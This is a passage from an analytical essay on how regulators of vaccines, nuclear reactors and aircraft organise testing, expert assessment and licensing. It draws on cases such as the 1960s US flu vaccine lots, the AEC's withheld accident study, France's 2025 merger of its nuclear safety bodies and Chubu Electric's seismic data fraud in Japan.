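In 1971 J. Anthony Morris, a microbiologist at the Division of Biologics Standards, complained to Senator Abraham Ribicoff that the Division had obstructed his research and tolerated flu vaccines that did little good. Ribicoff published the charges. A federal panel found "only a few minor irregularities" and no risk to the public, though it also found serious personnel problems, according to *Vaccine expert J. Anthony Morris dies at 95* (Bangor Daily News, 2014). Morris's superiors pursued a disciplinary case against him that reportedly included overdue library books.

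Ribicoff also asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate. Its 1972 report, *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*, was much more damaging than the panel's findings. The Division had released 221 lots of flu vaccine between 1966 and 1968, and 130 of them fell below its own standard for potency, a vaccine's ability to produce the intended effect. The manufacturers' results showed the shortfall for 115 of these lots. The other 15 had passed the manufacturers' tests but failed the Division's.

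One flu vaccine lot from September 1967 shows how little the government's tests counted. The manufacturer reported that its three strains were 100%, 171% and 149% as potent as the Division's reference vaccine. The Division measured 0.8%, 15% and 12%, but released the lot based on the manufacturer's figures. Under a 1962 instruction, staff were to use the Division's tests only to check whether a manufacturer could test reliably, not to decide whether to release or reject a lot.

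Laboratory staff marked 82 of the 115 lots as satisfactory although the figures were below the standard. One staff member did recommend rejecting a lot in which a strain had only 45% of the required potency, but the Division's assistant director released it. In July 1968 the head of the potency laboratory complained to the director about letting manufacturers "make and sell poor influenza vaccines for another season".

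The Division's defence was that its potency test, which measured how well vaccinated mice resisted flu, gave erratic results. The problem was real, and *Problems of influenza virus vaccine standardization* (Tauraso, O'Brien and Seligman, 1969) described a lack of reliable laboratory methods. But the potency laboratory later retested 55 of the weak lots using a newer method that the Division considered more reliable, and 48 still failed. The GAO found only one weak lot submitted in 1969 and 1970. Some of that improvement may be because the Division had lowered the required potency to 75% of the reference vaccine in 1969 and 80% in 1970.

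The flu lots are better evidence against a combined authority than the Cutter incident. The Division had accurate warnings from its own laboratory, but its own rules required it to disregard them. The GAO blamed staff for not following the standards and did not report any pressure from manufacturers. The Division may have disregarded the warnings because refusing more than half of the flu vaccine would have left the country short, and the same officials would have had to answer for that. If the testers had been separate, whoever decided on release would still have had this worry, but might have found it harder to ignore the results quietly.

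The Division had also left ineffective old products on the market. In 1969 its director acknowledged that most doctors did not consider several long-licensed products effective. The Division listed 75 of them, out of 263 licensed products, all dating from before the 1962 law that required drugs to be effective. Time reported the number as 32, which matches the GAO's count of vaccines on sale that contained one or more of the 75. The department's lawyers had told the Division that the secretary could give it the power to regulate effectiveness. The director disagreed with their legal reasoning and was reluctant to ask for that power. He wrote that a request would help those who wanted to merge the Division with the FDA into "one control agency".

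They got their way in 1972, when the government moved vaccine regulation from NIH to the FDA. Testing and licensing stayed together, but in an agency used to judging whether products worked. The FDA then had outside panels review the old vaccines and serums, and many left the market. GAO's *Answers to Questions on Selected FDA Bureau of Biologics' Regulation Activities* (1980) described a bureau still held back by weak scientific understanding of its products, difficulties in running good trials and the large number of products on sale.

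### Batch release today

CBER can still require a manufacturer to submit samples and a protocol for each batch and to wait for clearance. It often clears batches on the protocol alone, and it can ask for less from products with a good record. Its testing laboratory and the reviewers who assess new vaccines are in different offices, both under the centre's director.

Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut combines even more roles. It started in 1896 as a state institute for testing serums, and it now approves clinical trials, assesses vaccines, tests batches, monitors side effects and does its own research. However, most new vaccines go through the shared European procedure, so the institute does not decide on them alone. European countries also share batch testing. One official laboratory tests a batch, normally within 60 days, and other EU countries accept its certificate. The laboratories follow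 common guidelines, audit one another and compare results by testing the same samples, so an institute that was lenient with a vaccine it had helped to license would risk being noticed.

Britain kept testing and licensing apart for longer. The National Institute for Biological Standards and Control tested batches, while a separate body, now the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), granted licences. The two merged in 2013 because the government was abolishing the institute's parent, the Health Protection Agency. France's merger of its nuclear assessor and regulator, covered in the next section, was a more deliberate choice.

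The merged agency could move quickly in 2020. Its laboratory prepared to test batches of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine while its assessors were still reviewing the trial data, and the first patient was vaccinated six days after authorisation. This only modestly supports a merger, because two separate bodies can also work in parallel if the testers get samples early. Workman's laboratory also prepared in advance in 1955, so Cutter's vaccine could be released within a day.

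These bodies rarely refuse a batch, so it is hard to judge how well they perform. Refusals would be rare if manufacturers were careful, but also if the tests missed faults. The United States has had no outbreak like Cutter's from a killed vaccine since 1955, but better factories could explain that as much as government testing. A British case from 2004 suggests that the factories were the reason. The MHRA suspended the licence of Chiron's flu vaccine plant in Liverpool over bacterial contamination, and the United States lost nearly half of its expected supply. Chiron's own tests had found the bacteria, and MHRA inspectors then examined the plant.

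The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets the official test methods, is still changing them. Since 2025 it has been replacing tests that inject rabbits to see whether a product causes fever with tests on human cells or other laboratory methods.

The most visible recent dispute in the United States was over licensing. In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, the new head of CBER, overruled staff reviewers who had recommended licensing COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for a wider group of people than he approved. Prasad was stricter than his staff, whereas in the 1960s a senior official had overruled the laboratory to release a weak flu vaccine. The FDA published the internal memos on the COVID-19 vaccines within weeks, so outsiders could read both sides of the argument. By contrast, the flu vaccine decisions had stayed in the Division's files until a senator sent in auditors.

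## Technical assessors kept apart from the licensing authority

The flu vaccine decisions might have gone differently if one body had assessed the vaccine and another had released it. Reactor regulators have tried two forms of this separation. In the United States, a small committee of outside experts reviews the licensing staff's work and advises the officials who decide. In France, a separate institute with about three times as many staff as the licensing authority did most of the detailed analysis until 2025. The French institute was a technical support organisation, the specialist term for an expert body that analyses safety for a licensing authority but does not grant licences.

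### Fermi 1

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards dates from 1953. At first it advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which did not have to publish the committee's letters.

In January 1956 the AEC began considering an application to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a sodium-cooled fast breeder, a type of reactor meant to produce more fuel than it uses. The design drew on EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho whose core had partly melted two months earlier, for reasons nobody fully understood. The AEC's reviewers suggested waiting until further experiments had explained the accident, according to a short history of the plant on a website of EPFL, a Swiss university. In June the committee wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run on that site without endangering the public.

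The AEC issued a construction permit in August anyway. By law it had to encourage nuclear power as well as regulate it, and its chairman, Lewis Strauss, strongly favoured private reactors. But it also argued, reasonably, that the permit only allowed construction, and that the company would have to settle the open questions before it could operate the plant. Trade unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC. Justice William Douglas dissented because he expected the millions already spent on the building to sway the AEC in the company's favour when it judged the plant's safety. Kemmerer's two-stage licence has the same weakness.

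The AEC had not published the committee's letter. Congress learned of it because Thomas Murray, a commissioner who opposed the permit, mentioned the committee's doubts at a hearing. In 1957 Congress passed an act that made public hearings compulsory and gave the committee a legal role. The committee now had to review every application to build or run a power or test reactor, and the AEC had to publish the committee's reports, apart from any classified parts. By November the committee was working under the new law. ACRS's *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) is its formal report on a 60-megawatt test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio.

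The committee continued to review Fermi 1. ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) covers the company's application to start up at no more than one megawatt of heat, a small fraction of full power. On 5 October 1966, when the plant was running at higher power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. Three years later, the company was still preparing to restart the reactor, and the committee examined its plans in ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969).

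The 1966 accident is weak evidence that the committee was right. In 1956 the committee had worried that a fast reactor's core might behave as EBR-I's had. The accident was instead caused by a stray piece of metal, a hazard the committee had also missed when it reviewed the design in 1962. A better reason to think the AEC was wrong in 1956 is that it withheld the committee's warning.

### Why publication matters more than the advice

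The 1957 act did not oblige the AEC to follow the committee's advice, and its successor, the NRC, does not have to follow it either. But the act made the advice harder to ignore, because commissioners could no longer set aside a warning without Congress, the courts and the people who lived near the site knowing about it. The committee might also have already described a plant's weakest point, so opponents did not always need their own engineers to find it.

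The potency laboratory's 1968 complaint about poor flu vaccines was at least as blunt as the committee's 1956 letter, but it stayed inside the Division and had no visible effect until auditors found it four years later.

Publication may also make advisers more cautious. If a committee knows that opponents will quote its letter in court, it may settle its differences with the licensing staff first and then write a bland letter. A favourable letter could therefore mean that the plant was safe or that the committee had already obtained the changes it wanted in private. The committee has also influenced regulation as much through its questions as through its verdicts. In 1966 it pressed the AEC about what would happen if a melted core broke through the building around the reactor, and the AEC set up a task force. The long argument that followed led to the 2,200°F limit on fuel temperature.

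That kind of question may now be harder to raise. The White House (2025) issued Executive Order 14300 mainly to speed up reactor licensing. The order cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and required the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". An executive order cannot repeal the 1957 act, so the committee must still report on each new power reactor, but its discretionary work is more exposed to cuts.

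There is a decent case for the change, because a tenth copy of an approved design probably does not need a full review by scarce experts. But someone has to decide what counts as novel before the committee sees it, and the Fermi 1 plate would hardly have seemed noteworthy. A year after the order, the NRC cited the committee's reviews as one reason to drop its mandatory hearing.

### France splits assessment from decision, then merges them

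From 1976, French nuclear assessors worked in an institute inside the CEA, the state's atomic research agency, which designed and ran reactors. They had excellent access to knowledge, but their employer had a stake in some of the projects they assessed. In 2001 Parliament moved them into a new institute, IRSN, outside the CEA. The licensing authority, ASN, became independent of ministers in 2006.

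According to the Sénat's *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie* (2024), a summary of the bill that ended France's two-body system of nuclear safety, the safety authority (ASN) took the decisions and relied on a separate technical institute (IRSN) for about 300 files a year. IRSN had most of the expertise and did the research behind it, and the two bodies consulted each other constantly. IRSN had about 1,600 staff and ASN about 500, according to the record of a committee hearing at the Assemblée nationale (2024).

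The government first proposed a merger in early 2023, as a surprise addition to another nuclear bill, and the deputies rejected it. OPECST, the parliamentary office for science and technology, revived the idea in July. The government introduced a new bill in December, and the merged authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

Ministers said the old system could not cope with the work ahead. France planned six large new reactors, was studying eight more, and wanted to run existing reactors past 50 or even 60 years and support start-ups with small designs. The senators who examined the bill accepted much of this. They blamed delays on friction between ASN and IRSN and on the two bodies' different priorities, but gave no figure for how long the delays were. They expected a single body to make better use of scarce specialists, run one crisis centre instead of two, and give start-ups a single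 point of contact. They also hoped a stronger authority would help French reactors compete abroad, which is an odd aim for a safety regulator.

Critics objected mainly to who would control the experts. The trade union confederation CGT argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whoever takes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. An opinion posted by a CGT federation, FNEE-CGT (2023), added that the body receiving the advice should not set the terms of its publication alone. ANCCLI (2024), the association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites, wanted a new commission to check that the merged authority's internal rules were transparent enough. Parliament adopted a weaker measure, requiring the authority to present those rules to OPECST.

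The merger also caused some loss of knowledge before it happened. The Sénat acknowledged that uncertainty about the bill had already led staff to leave by the spring of 2024.

### The walls inside ASNR

The government's bill would have separated assessment from decision only in the cases that went to the authority's five-member board, about 30 a year, and would not have covered decisions to restart reactors. Senators extended the separation to all the roughly 300 files a year that need expert assessment. The final text, Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (2024), requires one person to be responsible for the assessment and another for the decision. ASNR must also publish the results of its assessments, normally at the same time as the decision, and consult standing groups of outside experts when it needs them.

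ASNR's *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025), the internal rules that the board adopted three weeks after the merger, sets out the details. If EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's power reactors, asks to change how it operates one of them, a case team takes the request. If the team needs an assessment, its coordinator discusses the questions with the lead assessor and then sends them in writing to the head of the relevant expert department. Nobody on the case team may join the assessment team, but the two teams meet regularly and tell each other about their contacts with EDF. A manager who has played no part in the case, and is not likely to take the decision, must approve the assessors' opinion. The case team then drafts the decision for the board or a senior official to sign.

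There are two exceptions. In an emergency, or when otherwise necessary, the official in charge can decide before the assessment is finished, after telling both teams. The board can also publish an opinion before the decision, for instance to help the public take part in a consultation.

The rules separate assessors from decision-makers only within each case, so an engineer can assess one file and help decide the next. Maxime Laisney, a deputy who had opposed the merger, criticised this at a January 2025 hearing recorded in OPECST's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur* (2025). He doubted that people could keep switching between the two cultures and suspected that operators would speak less openly to a case officer than to an expert. He asked for separate units with separate chains of command. Dominique Voynet, who was environment minister when Parliament created IRSN, also wanted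 a stricter separation.

ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, refused to create separate units. He said both jobs need engineers with the same skills, and some specialisms, such as the study of human and organisational causes of accidents, are too small to divide. He did not want units that communicated only through formal procedures. Stéphanie Guénot Bresson, a member of the board, said that operators were not worried about mixed teams and had already been meeting experts and case officers together. That answers Laisney's point about openness, at least on the operators' own account. The joint meetings also weaken the case for the merger, because they suggest that separation was keeping less knowledge from decision-makers than ministers implied.

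Representatives of employees on private contracts, about three quarters of the workforce, gave the first draft of the rules an unfavourable opinion but approved of the later changes. Representatives of the public officials declined to give an opinion because management would not promise to keep the officials' share of the workforce constant.

### The first two years

Publication has continued, and lists of expert opinions for each of the first four months of 2025 appeared on IRSN's old website under the heading ASNR (2025). In May 2026, ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DFP-2026-026697* (2026) confirmed that the authority publishes the opinions of its standing expert groups, whose members must keep them confidential until publication. The authority therefore still controls the timing, which was one of the unions' objections.

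The reorganisation is far from finished. Managers told OPECST in May that they had merged the support services first and were only now reorganising the technical staff, according to Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire*. The scientific council was due to start work in June, 17 months after the merger, and the computer systems will not be fully joined until the end of 2029. Abadie told the hearing that French nuclear installations remained satisfactorily safe, but that is a judgement on the operators, and two years would be too short to credit or blame the merger for the level of safety.

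Budget cuts are a more immediate problem. Abadie said that ASNR would lose about €30 million over three years from the €135 million it has for running costs and investment, excluding pay, and that the cuts would fall on research. IRSN might have faced the same cuts if it had stayed separate, so they do not prove that the merger was a mistake. But the senators had backed the merger partly to protect scarce expertise, which research keeps up to date.

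### Does separation remove pressure without losing knowledge?

In 1956 separation protected the assessment. The committee wrote what it thought, and the pressure fell on the AEC, which went ahead. That supports half of the premise, since advisers with no licence to grant could be candid, but the licensing authority could still ignore them. The committee also did not need much separation to be candid, since the regulator appoints its members and they rely heavily on the regulator's staff for calculations. A small committee therefore costs little and duplicates few experts, but it would struggle to find a mistake that the staff and the applicant had both missed.

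IRSN was better equipped to find such mistakes, but much of the knowledge was outside the body that signed the licences. It is unclear how much delay this caused. The senators saw a benefit in the merged authority speaking with one voice, but they also wrote that seeing the debates within the safety system reassures the public.

Separating assessors from decision-makers within one authority, and publishing the assessors' opinions, could achieve much of what separate agencies would. If ASNR's rules had applied to the weak flu vaccines, the Division would have had to publish its laboratory's measurements alongside each decision to release a lot, and it might well have decided not to release them. Outsiders still cannot object before a decision if the opinion is published on the same day, so an authority that expects to overrule its experts should publish their opinion first. ASNR's board can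 do this but does not have to.

ASNR's internal separation would have helped Bernice Eddy less. If the account of her monkey tests is right, her warning reached her superior and went no further. ASNR's assessors can ask to examine a problem that nobody has referred to them, and can start work themselves if it is serious enough, but only after discussing it with the other managers concerned. Those managers and the assessors all work under the same president. At IRSN, an assessor deciding whether to put a concern in writing did not answer to the authority that had granted the licence.

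## Licensing an industry while promoting it

Until 2001, France's nuclear assessors worked inside an agency that designed and ran reactors. In the United States, and later in Japan, the body that issued the licences was also tied to promoting nuclear power.

An agency can have a duty to promote an industry without both testing and licensing its products, and vice versa. The Division of Biologics Standards tested and licensed vaccines with no legal duty to help the firms that made them, and it still released weak flu vaccine. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote flying, but it left most testing of new aircraft to the manufacturers.

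An authority that has its own laboratories and a mandate to promote the industry, as the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did, can underfund inconvenient research or withhold the results.

### The accident study that the AEC kept back

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting and licensing the nuclear power industry, as NRC's *Our History* explains. The AEC also made the country's nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), by the NRC's historian, says that weapons and promotion took most of the agency's attention and money.

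In 1957 Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would add $500 million to the $60 million of accident cover that private insurers offered for each reactor. To inform the debate, the AEC had scientists at Brookhaven, one of its national laboratories, estimate the consequences of the worst accident a reactor could have. Their report, WASH-740, estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The scientists thought such an accident extremely unlikely but admitted that they could only guess at the odds.

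The act was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964 Representative Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the study before requesting an extension, and the agency agreed. Some of its officials expected better results this time, because engineers had learned a lot about reactors since 1957. But reactors had also grown, and the new study assumed a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, up from 100 to 200 in WASH-740.

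The Brookhaven team assumed that every safety system failed and that the building around the reactor had a large hole. After one early estimate of 45,000 deaths, the team decided to leave out casualties. In December 1964 it told the AEC that the worst accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. By January 1965 it had put the damage at $17 billion.

AEC officials then asked a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, how likely a catastrophe was. The firm had records covering about 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It was 95% sure that the risk was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. If the risk were one in 500, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be e^(−1,500/500), or about 5%. The firm believed that the true risk was lower, but the record was too short to prove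 it. With 100 reactors, a risk of one in 500 would mean a catastrophe about every five years.

The AEC needed a frightening worst case to justify the insurance, but the same figures would help opponents of nuclear power, and it particularly feared the coal industry. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that developed reactors, wanted to change the study's rules so that it covered only "reasonable accidents". Clifford Beck, the regulatory official in charge, proposed a short summary without numbers, followed months later by the details. He also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body, whose chairman suggested sending Congress only a brief statement.

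John Palfrey, one of the five AEC commissioners, wanted to publish the study. He pointed out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on a city but too large for the reactor's owner to bear, but he lost the argument. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter, which said that a major accident was now less likely but could have greater consequences, and gave no estimates of damage. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to print anything about the study. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a Californian reactor, asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that no new report existed or was planned. Congress extended the insurance for ten years. The AEC did not release the drafts until 1973.

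Walker doesn't think the secrecy deprived scientists of much, since the update mostly confirmed that a bigger reactor could do more harm. But he concludes that the agency's commitment to developing nuclear power compromised its regulation. It is hard to blame the combination of testing and licensing for this, because the AEC's own laboratory produced the findings and refused to soften its assumptions. The pressure to hide the result came mostly from those responsible for promoting reactors. Beck, a regulator, also helped to obscure the findings, but he might have feared a public outcry even in an agency with no duty to promote nuclear power.

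### The emergency cooling tests

The AEC had more trouble keeping its next secret, the results of tests on emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes, but the fuel keeps producing heat even after the reactor shuts down. Emergency pumps then have to flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 contractors at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested this four times on a small model, and about 90% of the emergency water flowed out of the broken pipe without reaching the core.

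The model was a poor copy of a real reactor. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But nobody had predicted the result, and that failure cast doubt on the computer programs manufacturers used to show that their cooling systems would work.

Researchers at Oak Ridge, another AEC laboratory, found a second problem. The metal tubes around the fuel turned brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although reactor makers claimed they would hold as long as they stayed below 2,700°F. The tubes also swelled more than industry tests had suggested, which could block the flow of water.

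For years the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety had urged it to do more research on water-cooled reactors, but the agency had given priority to other work. When Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the AEC's head of regulation, began investigating the Idaho results in early 1971, he learned that eight of the 12 researchers on the supporting work would lose their jobs within months without more funding. Technicians had dismantled the test model to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it.

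The AEC did not tell even the congressional committee that oversaw it about the problem until two members heard of it on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971. In June, before Hanauer's task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that capped the temperature of the fuel tubes at 2,300°F. At the time, more than 50 applications were waiting, some regions were short of electricity, and President Nixon had just announced support for a new type of reactor. Even so, the rules meant that two reactors in Florida faced a cut of 7% or 8% in their peak power.

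Some members of the task force had argued that the computer programs were too unreliable to settle the question. Two AEC engineers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had put similar objections in writing before the interim rules came out. Opponents of individual plants raised the same issue in one licensing case after another, so the AEC held a single national hearing on it, which ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973. Opponents' lawyers could question the agency's experts under oath, and the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages.

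Rosen and Colmar repeated their doubts at the hearing. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge, said he shared them and named colleagues who did too. Curtis Haire, who managed safety work in Idaho, testified that the AEC's reactor development division had held back some of his laboratory's reports. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which led the case against the rules, described his group's surprise at finding laboratory staff so close to its own position. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter on the group, opens with his testimony.

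The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did not take part in the Atomic Energy Commission's rule-making hearing. Its chairman, Siess (1972), told the commission in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that the public should get the committee's advice only in written consensus reports. Such reports need not reveal disagreements among the members, whereas the commission's own staff had to answer questions at the hearing about their disagreements.

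In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and tightened the assumptions that manufacturers had to make in their calculations. The industry had considered the old limit too strict, and many critics considered the new one too lax. Nobody could show from the available evidence who was right.

### The 1974 split and Three Mile Island

Congress abolished the AEC with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Holifield, who had prompted the WASH-740 update, introduced the bill, and the House passed it by 355 votes to 25. A new energy research agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over weapons, research and promotion. The NRC took over licensing, safety rules and inspection in January 1975. It had no mandate to promote nuclear power, but the act gave it a research office to check applicants' claims, so the licensing agency still did some testing. The national laboratories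 still did much of that research, and they now belonged to the agency that promoted nuclear power.

The NRC did take some steps that the AEC of 1965 would probably not have taken. In January 1979 it publicly withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a study, started by the AEC, that had been reassuring about reactor risks. In March it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

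Two weeks after the shutdown order, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency pumps started, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half of the core melted, though the NRC notes that no major release of dangerous radiation followed.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. In October 1979 it concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found traces of the AEC's old promotional outlook and said the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on large pipe breaks, the subject of the long cooling hearing, and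 neglecting smaller leaks and the people in the control room.

The most damaging finding was that the NRC had not alerted other plants after one of its officials warned, in a January 1978 memo, of the danger shown by a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve had stuck open there, and operators had also cut the emergency cooling too soon.

The Kemeny findings show that splitting the agency was not enough, but they don't show that it was useless. The NRC was four years old and had inherited most of its staff from the AEC's regulatory side, so old habits unsurprisingly survived. The Davis-Besse memo got lost at the NRC, which had no duty to promote anything, much as the flu vaccine complaint had got lost at the Division of Biologics Standards. Kemeny's commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single head. Carter kept the five but gave their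 chairman more power.

The separation between regulating and promoting nuclear energy has also weakened since then. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, and orders to speed up licensing followed in 2025. These changes still fall short of a duty to promote the industry.

### What Congress changed at the FAA

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety, and to promote civil aviation generally, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* This dual mandate drew little public attention until 11 May 1996, when a ValuJet airliner caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators, which give off heat as they work,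 had started the fire in the cargo hold.

In the days after the crash, the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, defended ValuJet as safe. It then emerged that FAA staff had suggested in February that the airline should have to requalify for its operating certificate. ValuJet stopped flying on 17 June, and the next day Peña asked Congress to give the FAA a single mission of "safety and only safety", a phrase recorded in the Congressional Record. That October, Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which included a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", although the section did not fully eliminate it.

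| Provision | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First item in the list of policy aims | Regulating air commerce, as in the next row | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate air commerce | "in a way that best promotes its development and safety" | "in a way that best promotes safety" |
| Civil aviation | "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |
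| The FAA head's duty | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and "safety of air commerce" |

Safety now came first, and the FAA no longer had to consider airlines' growth when regulating them. But it still had to encourage and develop civil aviation, and the new wording about technology arguably widened that duty. U.S. Code's *Title 49* (2008) still called the section on the FAA head's duty "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". The senator who had introduced an earlier version of the change said that it would settle the question of the FAA's mission "once and for all". But the lawmakers who negotiated the final text said in their report that they did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did, and were responding to a public perception of conflict.

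The mandate to promote aviation may not have caused the FAA's failures over ValuJet. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, partly blamed the FAA for rejecting its 1988 advice to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in this kind of hold. The FAA had thought the equipment too expensive for the number of lives it would save. A regulator with no interest in promoting aviation might make the same mistake.

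For these reasons, the FAA is a poor test of whether ending a promotional mandate makes a regulator stricter. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, critics focused on how much certification work the FAA had left to Boeing's own employees.

### Japan's regulator inside the ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. NISA officials could spend part of their careers promoting nuclear power and then return to regulation. In 2011 two power companies, Chubu and Shikoku, said NISA had asked them to pack public meetings with people who would ask favourable questions.

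On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant's defences assumed a tsunami of about six metres, but the one that followed was about 14 metres high. It flooded the plant and knocked out most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in July 2012 that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but never gave it specific instructions. In 2009 TEPCO told NISA that a repeat of a great tsunami in the year 869 might reach nearly nine metres, enough to swamp the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Again NISA did not order any changes. TEPCO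 had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but it didn't tell NISA until four days before the disaster.

The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said that regulators asked the companies' opinion whenever they planned a new rule, and that the companies used their greater expertise to delay or weaken the rules.

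NISA's place in the ministry probably contributed to its failures, and Japan's government admitted in June 2011 that this arrangement had slowed the response to the accident. But the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked NISA's reviews, made a similar mistake even though it sat outside the ministry and had no job promoting reactors. In the early 1990s its advisers considered whether plants should have to withstand a long loss of power, and asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why this was unnecessary. Dependence on the companies for knowledge would explain both bodies' failures better than the promotional mandate does.

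Some support for this comes from inspections by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), NISA's technical support organisation. Its staff copied a manual for inspecting reactor fuel almost word for word from the company that made the fuel, including a mistake about the length of the rods. An official said JNES could not get the data it needed without the company.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

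In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA is formally part of the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The law also restricted its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power. After separating regulation from promotion in this way, Japan combined technical assessment with licensing in 2014, when the NRA absorbed JNES.

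The NRA has been much tougher than NISA. Operators had to show that their reactors met new rules on earthquakes and tsunamis before restarting them, and by the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted. In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

Chubu, one of the companies that had packed the public meetings, owns the Hamaoka plant on the coast south-west of Tokyo. To restart two of the plant's reactors, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. According to The Independent, it told the NRA that it had simulated 20 patterns of earthquake waves and used the one closest to their average. In September 2023 the NRA approved the resulting estimate of 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

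Chubu had not used that method. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that the company might have used different data from those it presented, according to an AFP report on TerraDaily. The NRA began an inquiry and suspended its review of the plant in December. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the affair a "fabrication of screening data" (Jiji Press, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*, 2026). In March 2026 Chubu reported to the NRA that it had been choosing waves by an undisclosed method since at least 2018, and had deliberately picked some that were not the average (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report*). The company also admitted that staff might have wanted to make the plant look safer and speed up the review.

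The choice of wave can matter a lot. If the strength of shaking in the 20 simulations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15% of the average, the gentlest will usually be about 28% below the average. A reviewer who is shown only that wave, and told it is the average one, cannot detect the difference.

In July 2026 NRA inspectors found that the fraud had continued after their investigation opened (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe*). Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up and sensed "malicious intent", according to Nuclear Engineering International. He told his staff to find out whether executives were involved.

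The NRA handled the affair better than the AEC handled WASH-740 and the Idaho tests. It denounced a company in public and stopped a restart that the government, which wants more nuclear power, would have welcomed. But it had approved the estimate, and it took ten months after the tip to suspend the review. Having no promotional mandate made it easier for the NRA to act on the fraud, but did not help it notice it. To detect it, the NRA could have asked for all 20 simulations, as the FDA asks for every patient's records, or run its own set from Chubu's inputs. After absorbing JNES, it had specialists who could have attempted those runs.

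## Tests delegated to the manufacturer: aircraft

Japan's regulator had to trust the earthquake simulations that Chubu chose to show it. American aircraft regulation relies even more on the manufacturer. Boeing's employees run most of the tests on a new Boeing, and some of them also sign on the FAA's behalf that the aircraft has passed.

### Three certificates

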